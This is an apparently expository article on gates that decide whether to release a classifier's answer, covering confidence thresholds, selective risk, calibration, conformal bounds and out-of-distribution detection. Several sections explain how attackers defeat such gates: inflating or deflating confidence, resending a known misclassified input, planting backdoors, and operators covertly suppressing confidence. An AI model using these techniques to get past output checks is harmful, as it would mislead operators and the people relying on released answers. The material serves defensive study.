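# Deciding whether to release a machine-learning model's answer when adversaries can manipulate its confidence

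## What it means to decide whether to release a model's answer

Admission control, in machine learning, means deciding whether to release a model's answer after the model has run but before anyone sees it. The component that decides, called the gate, either releases the answer or abstains, which can mean refusing outright, sending the case to a person or using a simpler fallback. Engineers have studied classifiers with a reject option since the 1950s, mostly to catch errors that no one caused on purpose. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018), the write-up of a keynote, treats the release decision as a security mechanism, which has to work even when the person sending the query wants it to fail.

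*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes an ordinary use, with no attacker. A classifier labels the smears, and the system keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and defers the rest. Most of the theory below comes from settings like this one.

### The classifier and the gate

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list. Papernot's example is an insurer's model that sorts people into three groups: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, low risk. For each person a neural network computes one number per label, the logit, which can be any real number and is larger for labels the network favours. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

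$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier answers with the label that has the highest value. A confidence score is any number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. The usual choice is the top softmax value, here 0.67. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces the use of this score for abstention in deep networks to Geifman and El-Yaniv in 2017, and the Pap smear study still uses it as the standard baseline.

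"Probabilities" is too strong a term for these outputs. They add up to 1 whatever the input is, so the insurer's model cannot return "none of these". Papernot imagines giving it the records of a near-sighted patient. The model has to put that patient in one of its three groups, and the score can still be high. The score also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top score from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing the top label or adding any evidence about the patient.

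Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe the system as a classifier $h$ paired with a function $g$ that assigns the confidence score. Given a threshold $\tau$, the system releases $h(x)$ if $g(x,h) \ge \tau$ and otherwise returns a symbol for "no answer".

### Papernot's proposal

Computer security has long had a standard picture of such a gatekeeper. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The report set three requirements: nobody can tamper with the monitor, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough to analyse and test completely.

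Papernot applies this to machine learning by treating users as the sources, prediction queries as the requests, and the model or its prediction as the guarded resource. The list is harder to carry over because Anderson's concept presupposes positive identification of all users at all times. Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder similarly concluded that checking every access requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Many services built on a model can identify their users no better than a search engine can. Even a perfect login would not stop a customer with a valid account from sending a doctored image.

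Papernot proposes checking the query instead of the person. He would run the model in a sandbox, so that its output reaches nobody, then examine the input and answer together to decide whether the pair may join the pool of answers. He wants this check to stop both adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make the model err, and reconnaissance, such as the systematic querying an attacker uses to build a copy of the model.

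The default matters too. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. They reason that a design mistake in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in one that lists forbidden cases tends to let something through, which goes unnoticed in normal use. A filter that releases everything except known attacks works by exclusion. Papernot's example of the permission approach is a gate that withholds every answer whose confidence is too low. The argument doesn't apply perfectly to such a gate, because someone who can't open their own file knows that something is wrong, but someone told only that the model was not confident enough usually can't tell whether the refusal was a mistake.

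Papernot writes that attackers will likely adapt to the confidence threshold, but with more effort than before. He sees two deeper obstacles. First, the gate would ideally admit only inputs from the distribution for which the model was built, but nobody knows that distribution. Second, attackers can manipulate confidence by modifying the input to change the magnitude of the logits, much as the doubling did above. A high softmax value indicates only that the training data offered no competing label for the input, and the training data may not be relevant to that input at all. He suggests measuring support in the training data instead, as his method Deep k-Nearest Neighbors does. He also expects any such gate to reject some legitimate inputs, and often to reject more of them as it catches more adversarial ones.

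A confidence gate does well on one of Anderson's three requirements, because the system can easily run it on every query. It does less well on being small enough to verify. Anyone can inspect the line of code that compares the score with a threshold, but the score comes from a large neural network that nobody can test completely. The gate does worst on resisting tampering, because the attacker supplies the input from which the system computes the score and so doesn't need to touch the gate's code.

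All this happens at test time, when the finished model is answering queries. Papernot distinguishes it from model assurance, which takes place during training and aims to establish that the model meets its security requirements. Fail-safe defaults take a different form during training. A system that keeps learning from incoming data can train a candidate model on each new batch and compare it with the current model on held-out examples. If performance has changed too much, the system discards the candidate and the batch. This check determines which model goes into service, and the gate then controls what happens to each of that model's answers. Papernot wants both for the same reason that ordinary software needs runtime protection. A program can comply with its policy and still contain a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers exploit. Both also need a policy to enforce. Papernot could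 use a formal definition for privacy, but for security he had only the informal requirement that the model do its task correctly and do nothing else.

### Where to put the threshold

Costs determine the threshold. Suppose that releasing a wrong answer costs 100, that a human review costs 5, and that releasing a correct answer costs nothing. For a given input, let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer is correct. Releasing the answer then costs $100(1-p)$ on average, while a review costs 5 whatever $p$ is. Release is at least as cheap when

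$$100(1-p) \le 5, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p \ge 0.95.$$

At $p = 0.97$ the expected cost of release is 3, so the gate should release the answer. At $p = 0.90$ it is 10, twice the cost of a review, so the gate should send the answer to review. In general, the gate should release when $p$ is above 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. Since this rule picks the action with the lower expected cost for each input, no other rule can have a lower expected cost overall.

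This is Chow's rule. C. K. Chow worked on character recognition in the 1950s and set out the optimum in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the version for many labels: with an error costing 1 and a rejection costing $c$, reject when the highest class probability is at most $1-c$. Here $c$ is 5/100, or 0.05. (At exactly 0.95 that version rejects and the one above releases. The two actions cost the same, so it makes no difference.)

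The rule requires only checking whether the probability of a label exceeds a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with $c = 0.2$, where once the probability exceeds 0.8, it doesn't matter whether it is above 0.88 or above 0.96. This helps the designer, who has to get only one comparison right, but it also helps an attacker, who has to change only that comparison. In the example with costs of 100 and 5, moving a score from 0.94 to 0.96 is enough to change the decision.

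The derivation also fixes the cost of a review at 5, which assumes that reviewers never err. If they get 2% of the referred cases wrong, the expected cost of a review rises to 5 + 2 = 7 and the threshold falls to 0.93. With only two labels, the top probability is never below 0.5, so the gate should release every answer once a review costs more than half as much as an error.

A more serious problem is that $p$ is the true probability of being correct, and the system has only a score. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Suppose the score is 0.97 on a group of inputs for which the model is right only 90% of the time. The gate will release those answers at an expected cost of 10 each, although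 reviewing them would cost only 5 each. The 2000 paper deals with estimation errors, whereas an attacker can choose which inputs get the wrong scores.

### Release rate and selective risk

Suppose 1,000 queries arrive and the gate releases 800 answers, 16 of which are wrong. The release rate is 800/1,000, or 80%. The selective risk, the error rate among released answers, is 16/800, or 2%. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) defines both with similar counts and calls them coverage and risk. Most papers use "coverage" for the release rate.

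The gate's benefit depends on how often the model would have been wrong without it. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. Then the 200 withheld answers include 84 errors and 116 correct answers that didn't need review. At the costs above, the total is 16 × 100 + 200 × 5 = 2,600, compared with 10,000 for releasing everything and 5,000 for reviewing everything. Rabanser and Papernot compare real gates with an ideal one that releases every correct answer before any wrong one. With 900 correct answers available, the ideal gate could release 800 without an error, so its released answers would be 100% accurate, compared with 98% for this gate. Rabanser and Papernot call this difference of 2 percentage points the selective classification gap.

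Selective risk is hard to interpret without the release rate, because a gate that releases only one very easy answer in a thousand has a risk of zero. Researchers therefore vary the threshold over its whole range and plot selective risk against release rate. The curve is noisy at strict thresholds, where the gate releases few answers, and *Explicit Abstention Knobs* warns against interpreting risk estimates based on fewer than 50 released answers.

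The 2% selective risk is an average over every answer the gate releases, while the 5% in Chow's rule is the highest chance of error at which the next answer should be released. An operator who confuses the two might loosen the threshold until selective risk reaches 5%. If the score ranks answers sensibly, the newly released ones will be wrong more than 5% of the time well before then, and releasing them will cost more on average than reviewing them.

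If an attacker adds 20 crafted queries to the 1,000 and every one gets a wrong answer released, the selective risk over all 820 released answers rises to 36/820, or about 4.4%. That may look tolerable even though every attack succeeded. For this reason, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) uses adversarial selective risk, which is the error rate among released answers, at a chosen release rate, when an attacker has altered the inputs.

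### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be well calibrated, rank answers well, or both. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. If a score is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. The common measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the absolute difference between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. Ranking depends only on the order of the scores. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

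Take ten answers, eight correct and two wrong, and two ways of scoring them.

| | Score on the 8 correct answers | Score on the 2 wrong answers | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Released at threshold 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 | 10, of which 2 wrong |
| Score B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 1 | 8, none wrong |

Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless to a gate, because every threshold releases either all ten answers or none. Score B is badly calibrated (the answers at 0.60 are all correct, those at 0.55 all wrong), but a threshold of 0.58 separates right from wrong without a mistake. Someone with labelled examples could find that threshold, while someone who took 0.95 from Chow's rule would release nothing. A gate whose threshold comes from costs therefore needs calibration as well as ranking. If the threshold comes from labelled data, good ranking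 can be enough, provided that future queries resemble that data.

Repairing calibration may therefore not improve the gate at all. Rabanser and Papernot point out that if recalibration preserves the order of the scores, then at a fixed release rate the system releases the same answers, with the same errors. Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, divides all logits by a constant $T$, which nearly preserves the order but can change it. For example, an input with logits 1, 0 and −10 has a top softmax value of 0.73 at $T = 1$, and an input with logits 1.6, 0 and 0 has one of 0.71. At $T = 0.5$ the values are 0.88 and 0.92, so the order is reversed.

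In practice the reordering seems to matter little. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks of increasing size on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. Temperature scaling consistently reduced the calibration error but left the selective classification gap largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks, which can genuinely reorder the answers, reduced the gap most. Rabanser and Papernot also caution that a higher AUROC does not guarantee higher accuracy among the released answers. AUROC summarizes the whole ordering, whereas a deployed gate uses one threshold.

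### Who the adversary may be

The attacker who matters most for Papernot's gate is a user who can alter the model's inputs but nothing else. To make the threat measurable, researchers usually set a perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a stated distance. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* lets the attacker replace an input $x$ with any $x'$ for which $\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$. In one common version, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Papernot objected that such limits make sense only for images.

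A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and the gate, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and see the answers. Papernot doubts that secrecy helps the defender much. Insiders leak models, and people who own a device can reverse-engineer the software on it. An attacker can also train a substitute model on the black box's answers, then craft inputs against the substitute that often work on the original too.

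The attacker's gain depends on whether the attack raises or lowers the score. An overconfidence attack raises it so that the gate releases a wrong answer, while an underconfidence attack lowers it so that the gate withholds a correct one. Underconfidence attacks do harm by filling the review queue. At 5 per review, a thousand such queries cost the operator 5,000.

Some of these users just want a favourable decision and have no interest in breaking anything. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) models people who change the features an algorithm sees without becoming any better qualified. The model limits these changes by their cost rather than by their distance from the original features. In that model, abstention can deter manipulation by making it harder or more expensive, when manipulation is already costly but not prohibitively so. This favours gates, but it assumes that people weigh costs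 against benefits, which a determined saboteur may not do.

Someone who corrupts training data acts much earlier. They control some of the examples or labels and may know little about the finished model, which does not exist yet, but the flaw they introduce lasts. Papernot (2019), in slides with the same title as the keynote, describes an attacker who submits poisoned points to shift the model's decision boundary gradually. Another attacker might plant a backdoor, which makes the model respond to a trigger the attacker chose. If the response is wrong but has high confidence, a gate that looks only at confidence will release it. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) notes that flipped labels or noisy features could instead lower a model's confidence. An attacker who corrupts the labelled examples used to set the gate's threshold changes the threshold itself. In Papernot's view, the defender's one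 advantage is that the attacker has to commit to a backdoor first, and the defender can modify the model afterwards.

The system's operator can also be the adversary, in which case the victims are the people who rely on the system's answers. The operator controls the model, the score and the threshold, and knows everything about them. *Confidential Guardian* demonstrates that an institution can covertly suppress confidence in chosen regions of the input space while accuracy stays high, which lets it present discrimination as caution. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, lists hiding errors and denying service among the possible aims. A gate offers no protection here because the adversary controls it, so the people it turns away would need an independent way to check the confidence scores.

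## What a confidence score can guarantee when the data distribution is unknown

Papernot's first obstacle was that nobody knows the distribution of inputs for which a model was built. With labelled examples from the same distribution as the future queries, an operator can still get one kind of guarantee, a bound on the gate's error rate, without knowing anything else about that distribution.

### What held-out data can prove

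Suppose the operator fixes the model, the score and the threshold, then checks 300 released answers to independently drawn inputs and finds them all correct. If the selective risk were 1%, the chance of this result would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. A higher risk would make it even less likely, so the operator can state with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. Here, "95% confidence" means that this way of computing bounds gives a false one at most one time in twenty, which is unrelated to the model's confidence score.

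If some answers were wrong, the same reasoning needs the binomial distribution. With $k$ errors among $n$ released answers, the upper bound $b$ on the selective risk is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound is false. The gate in the first section got 16 of 800 released answers wrong. Its observed risk was 2%, and with $\delta = 0.05$ the bound is about 3.0%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, build their method on this equation, which they credit to Gascuel and Caraux (1992).

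The calculation is valid only if the operator fixed the threshold before looking at these examples. Someone who tries a thousand thresholds and keeps one that released no errors may have picked one that did so by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm sorts $m$ labelled examples by confidence and runs a binary search for the loosest threshold whose bound stays below a target. The search tests $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ thresholds, so they divide $\delta$ by that number. With 1,000 examples, the search tests ten thresholds, and each bound may be false with probability 0.5% instead of 5%. If 300 released answers contain no errors, the risk bound is then 1.75% instead of 1%, and the operator would need 528 error-free answers to bring it back to 1%.

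The proof is a sketch, and it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search picks each one after seeing the previous result. An operator with enough data can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold on one labelled set and testing it on another, which requires no correction.

The share of answers that can be released under a guarantee depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\delta$ to 0.001 and used the top softmax value as the score. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they released 78.6% of answers with a target of 1% error, and the error on separate test images was 0.92%. On CIFAR-100, they released only 21.3% with a target of 2%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a ResNet-50 network with the same 2% target released 25.9% of its answers, or 59.4% when an answer counted as correct if the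 true label was among the network's five best guesses. The test error stayed below the bound in every case they report.

The bound is valid even if the score is not a probability or ranks answers badly. If it ranks them badly, the gate has to withhold more answers and may not reach the target at all.

### Repeating one error

The bound requires the labelled examples and the future queries to be independent draws from one distribution. Queries from ordinary customers may come close to meeting this requirement, but an attacker has no reason to send queries that do.

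In the first section's example, the gate released answers to 800 of 1,000 queries, and 16 of those answers were wrong. Suppose an attacker finds one of the 16 queries that got a wrong answer and sends it another 200 times. The input is the same, so the score is the same, and the gate releases the wrong answer every time. Now 216 of the 1,000 released answers are wrong, and the selective risk has risen from 2% to 21.6%, although the operator had bounded it at 3.0%.

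This attacker only needed to know that the model gets this input wrong, and didn't change a pixel or manipulate the score. The bound was calculated correctly, but it doesn't apply to queries that someone has selected. With $N$ copies of the input, the risk is $(16+N)/(800+N)$, which approaches 100% as $N$ grows.

An operator could filter out exact duplicates, but the attacker could then rotate through all 16 errors or send slight variants of them. To be safe from this attack, the gate would have to release no errors, and random testing can't establish that. Finding no errors in $n$ randomly tested answers only bounds the risk at roughly $3/n$. For 300,000 answers that bound is 0.001%, which is low for random queries but doesn't stop an attacker who has found one of the remaining errors.

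### Split conformal prediction

Another kind of guarantee applies to a set of labels instead of a single answer. Split conformal prediction builds a prediction set that contains the true label with a chosen probability. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, trace the method to Papadopoulos and others in 2002 and describe it for numerical predictions. For a classifier with a 90% target it goes like this:

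1. Train the model, and set aside 99 labelled examples that it has not seen. These are the calibration examples.
2. Compute a nonconformity score for the true label of each one. A simple choice is 1 minus the label's softmax value, so a true label with a softmax value of 0.67 gets 0.33.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. With $n$ examples and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the position is $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, here 0.9 × 100.
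4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label, and put in the set each label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.80 and the model gives three labels softmax values of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Their nonconformity scores are 0.33, 0.76 and 0.91, so the set contains the first two labels.

Scoring the new input's true label along with the 99 calibration labels gives 100 scores. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It is therefore among the 90 smallest with probability 90%, and in that case the set contains the true label. Ties can only raise the probability. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but the attacker's 200 copies are not exchangeable with the calibration examples.

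As with the binomial bound, the model can be poor and its softmax values badly calibrated. The sets are then large but still contain the true label as often as promised. Too little calibration data also makes the sets large. With eight calibration examples, the rule uses the ninth smallest of eight scores, which Barber and colleagues define as infinite, so every set contains every label.

The 90% is also an average over the calibration examples that the operator might have drawn. With 99 independent examples and no ties, set coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across draws, so an unlucky operator could easily end up with 86%.

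### Set coverage does not bound selective risk

If an operator releases an answer whenever the prediction set contains exactly one label, the guarantee doesn't imply that at most 10% of the released answers will be wrong.

Suppose the system builds 1,000 sets with 90% set coverage. About 100 of them may miss the true label. If 500 sets contain a single label, the guarantee allows all 100 misses to fall among them, which would make the selective risk 100/500, or 20%. In general, if a share $\alpha$ of the sets miss the true label and the gate releases a share $c$ of the answers, the guarantee bounds the selective risk only at $\alpha/c$.

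There is some reason to expect misses, where the set omits the true label, to be more common among the released sets. A set that contains every label can't miss, so all misses come from smaller sets, and the gate releases sets that contain exactly one label.

One remedy is to require higher set coverage. If half the sets will contain only one label, a miss rate of 1% keeps the selective risk below 2%. But stricter coverage makes the sets larger, so fewer of them will contain only one label, which lowers $c$ and loosens the bound again. It is usually simpler to measure the selective risk directly, since that is what the operator cares about. This means treating "the set has one label" as an ordinary gate, counting its errors on fresh labelled data and applying the binomial bound.

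A later section discusses robust prediction sets, which are designed to keep their set coverage when an attacker changes the input within a perturbation budget.

### Averages and individual inputs

The guarantees so far are averages over inputs, so they can hold even when the model is always wrong for some group. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, using a range that should be right 95% of the time. If 4% of patients are under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and still reach 95% overall by being right for 99% of the others. An attacker who can choose inputs would send only inputs from the group where the ranges are wrong.

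Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can usefully guarantee 95% coverage at each individual input without assumptions about the distribution. In Barber and colleagues' restatement, a method that achieved this for every distribution would have to return ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input, except those that have a positive probability of recurring exactly. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) summarizes a 2005 version of the result as showing that any such method must produce a trivial prediction set when the features are continuous.

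The reason is that a finite sample contains almost no information about any one point. For any input not in the data, another possible distribution agrees with the true one nearly everywhere but gives completely different outcomes in a tiny region around that input. If the region is small enough, the sample will almost certainly miss it. The method then can't distinguish the two distributions, so to be valid under both it has to allow for both outcomes. The same argument applies to every possible outcome, so the set has to include them all.

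The proof depends on allowing such abrupt changes. If the relation between inputs and outcomes is smooth, nearby examples are informative, and some methods achieve coverage at each input that approaches the target as the sample grows. But this guarantee depends on smoothness, which the operator can't confirm from the data alone.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude method meets it by raising overall coverage to 99.5%. Even if all the misses then fall in one group of 10%, that group's miss rate is 5%. But 99.5% coverage gives the doctor much wider ranges than 95% would. Their main theorem shows that no distribution-free method can do substantially better than this crude one. The difficulty comes from requiring coverage for every conceivable group, including groups of patients with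 nothing in common. When they restricted the requirement to simpler groups, such as patients within some distance of a given patient, a modified version of split conformal prediction could meet it.

A gate's operator can check the confidence score on groups named in advance, given enough labelled examples in each. A guarantee for groups that nobody has thought of yet is much harder to obtain.

### Confidence far from the training data

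*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large class of networks can give high confidence scores to inputs far from anything in the training data. A gate that relies on the score may therefore fail to withhold answers for such inputs.

A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network made of ReLUs and linear operations divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, the point $\alpha x$ moves outward in a straight line and, since there are finitely many regions, eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there each logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the logit with the highest rate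 and the others keeps growing, so its softmax value approaches 1.

Suppose there are two labels, and in the outermost region their logits are $\alpha$ and $0.5\alpha$. At $\alpha = 2$ the gap is 1 and the top softmax value is 0.73. At $\alpha = 20$ the gap is 10 and the value is 0.99995, although the network was given no evidence about such inputs. A gate with a threshold on this score doesn't solve the problem. Temperature scaling doesn't either, because if the logits are divided by 2, the same confidence occurs at $\alpha = 40$.

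The theorem holds for almost every direction if no two labels have identical linear weights in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak. A more serious limitation is that inputs must be able to grow without bound. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images.

Their experiments suggest that the problem affects images anyway. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, and its average top softmax value was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and 0.83 on random noise. They then multiplied each noise image by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence (the median was 8.1) and clipped the pixels to the valid range. Confidence was above 95% for 99.9% of the resulting images.

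Noise deliberately altered to raise the score was worse, with an average confidence of 1.000. The AUROC for telling it from real test images was 0.035, so it almost always scored higher than the real images. A gate with a threshold on this score would release answers to the noise more readily than answers to the real images.

ReLU networks give high confidence on inputs far from the training data, but not all classifiers do. In a radial basis function network, training examples contribute less to the logits the farther they are from the input. Far from all the training examples, the logits become nearly equal, so with ten labels each softmax value is close to 0.1. Training can also reduce a ReLU network's high confidence on distant inputs, but does not eliminate it. When Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to have low confidence on noise, the median scaling factor needed to reach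 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The confidence score may not drop for unfamiliar inputs, so a system could use a separate detector to find them, a task called out-of-distribution detection. The detector must sort new inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. This is difficult because it trains only on familiar inputs, and an input can be unfamiliar in many ways.

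*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, studies when out-of-distribution detection can be learned. It considers a collection of possible situations, each consisting of a familiar and an unfamiliar distribution. Detection is learnable for that collection if one algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets as close as desired to the lowest error its class of detectors allows. The algorithm must do this in every situation, at a rate that doesn't depend on which situation is the real one.

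If the collection includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable by any class of detectors that can both accept and reject inputs. This is because some inputs may be plausible under both the familiar and the unfamiliar distribution. Whether to accept them depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are among the queries, and the training data contain no information about that.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is unlearnable when three conditions hold: the detectors have limited complexity (finite VC dimension, a standard measure), some detector accepts infinitely many inputs, and at least one detector flags each input. Detectors built from fully connected neural networks can learn the task for all non-overlapping situations only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

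Digital images technically meet that last requirement because there are finitely many of them, but this helps little in practice. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels, which makes more than $10^{7000}$ possible images. Without further assumptions, seeing some of them provides no information about the rest.

The more useful positive results make further assumptions about the data. Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, first strengthen the negative result by showing that ruling out overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the detectors can be arbitrarily complex and the amount of data needed can differ between situations. They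 then show that detection becomes learnable if the familiar and unfamiliar inputs are separated by more than some known distance, or if they don't overlap and one distribution has a sufficiently smooth density. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, one fixed amount of data is enough for every situation.

When familiar and unfamiliar inputs are separated by a known distance, the detector accepts any input within that distance of a training example, because no unfamiliar input can be that close, and rejects everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of permission-based gate. As training data accumulate, the detector rejects fewer familiar inputs.

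Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real benchmarks may have such favourable properties, which would explain why detectors do reasonably well on them despite the negative theorems. That is plausible when a detector has to tell photographs of animals from photographs of house numbers. It is much less reassuring under attack, because a tiny change to a familiar image produces an input well within the distance at which this detector accepts everything.

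One can also change the problem by letting the learner see the unlabelled test inputs. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) builds on theory of this kind, which a later section discusses.

### Label noise and lack of knowledge

A low score can have two causes. One is label noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose two people have identical records at the insurer from the first section, and one develops diabetes while the other doesn't. No model given only those records can be right about both, and more records of the same kind won't help. The other cause is missing knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, as with the near-sighted patient. The training data included no one like that patient, and adding suitable data would fix the problem.

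A single softmax value doesn't show whether the outcome is inherently random or the network lacks relevant data. On a two-label problem, 0.5 could mean either. Worse, the network may give a high value even when it lacks relevant data, as Hein and colleagues showed.

Bayesian methods represent missing knowledge by keeping many possible models in play. They start from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the model's parameters $\theta$ before any data. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data $D$ to give the posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$, and the prediction averages over all the parameters:

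$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

Plausible models agree when the data determine the answer. Otherwise they may disagree, and the average of their predictions is then less confident than the individual models' predictions.

A deep ensemble is a simpler approach with a similar effect. It trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their softmax values. Suppose there are four networks and two labels. If all four networks give the first label 0.5, they agree that the case is a toss-up. If two give it 0.99 and two give it 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but because the networks disagree. The gate should withhold the answer in both cases. If the operator had trained only one of the disagreeing networks, it would have given one of the labels 0.99, and the gate would have released the answer. The reason for the 0.5 also matters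 after the gate abstains, because collecting more data helps when the networks disagree for lack of knowledge, but a noisy case needs a different kind of evidence, such as another medical test.

Bayesian averaging and ensembles also rely on assumptions. The Bayesian average depends on the prior and the family of models, and if no model in the family is close to the truth, the posterior can concentrate on a wrong one. For a deep network, nobody can compute the integral exactly, so practical methods approximate it. Ensembling assumes that the members will disagree where data are missing. This isn't guaranteed, because they share the same training data and usually the same architecture, so they can make the same mistake. Far from the data, each ReLU network in the ensemble becomes nearly certain of a label, and averaging lowers the confidence only if the networks predict different labels.

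Deep ensembles generally gave the best uncertainty estimates in a large comparison of methods under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same (Ovadia and others, 2019, cited by Ginsberg and colleagues). But every method's estimates got worse as the shift grew, so they were least reliable on the inputs where a gate most depends on them.

A more elaborate score is not always better on ordinary data. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, switching off random parts of it each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. Geifman and El-Yaniv found that it did about as well as the plain softmax value on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at a release rate of 60%, the softmax gate had a selective risk of 10% and the dropout gate more than 20%. Rabanser instead builds an ensemble from a single training run by comparing the predictions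 of versions of the network saved along the way. He reports state-of-the-art selective prediction with less compute than training several networks.

### The gap between real and ideal gates

All these sources of error contribute to the selective classification gap, which is Rabanser and Papernot's measure of how far a gate falls short of an ideal one. If the model's accuracy on all inputs is $a$ and the release rate is $c$, the ideal gate's accuracy is 1 when $c \le a$ and $a/c$ when $c > a$. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and 95% of its answers are released, only 94.7% of the released answers would be correct even with an ideal gate.

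The ideal gate is a severe standard because it selects answers by whether they turn out to be correct, even when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of being right on each of 500 easy inputs and an 81% chance on each of 500 hard ones, with all errors due to label noise. Its overall accuracy is 90%. If each gate releases half the answers, the ideal gate would be 100% accurate, while the best achievable gate would release the easy half and be 99% accurate. A gate with a useless score would pick at random and be 90% accurate. Bad ranking accounts for 9 points of its 10-point gap from the ideal, and no score could remove the remaining point.

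Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is at most the sum of five terms.

| Source of error | What it measures | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | How often even the best possible answer to a released input would be wrong | Repeated labelling, where the noise comes from annotators' mistakes |
| Limited model | How far the model falls short of the best possible answers | A larger model, or training on a stronger model's outputs |
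| Ranking | Accuracy lost by releasing the wrong inputs | Ensembles, or a score that uses the network's internal features |
| Finite sample | Random error in estimating the threshold and accuracy | More evaluation data (halving the error takes four times as much) |
| Training and shift | Imperfect optimization, and differences between training and test data | Better training, or adaptation to the new data |

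The sum is an upper bound and can be loose. In the example with the useless score, the noise term is 10 points, because Rabanser and Papernot measure noise over the answers the gate releases. The ranking term adds 9. The bound is therefore at least 19 points, while the true gap is 10. The terms also interact, since a larger model often improves the ranking too. The table works better as a list of things to investigate than as a measure of how much each one contributes to the gap.

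Their experiments varied these sources one at a time. Larger networks came closer to the ideal on CIFAR-100 and on a collection of car photographs. To study noise, they used CIFAR images relabelled by several people, and found that accuracy at a given release rate was lower on images where the labels disagreed more. To study shift, they used corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and tissue images for cancer detection from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. The gap widened with more severe corruption and was also wider on the new hospital system's images, and under shift abstaining no longer separated easy inputs from hard ones.

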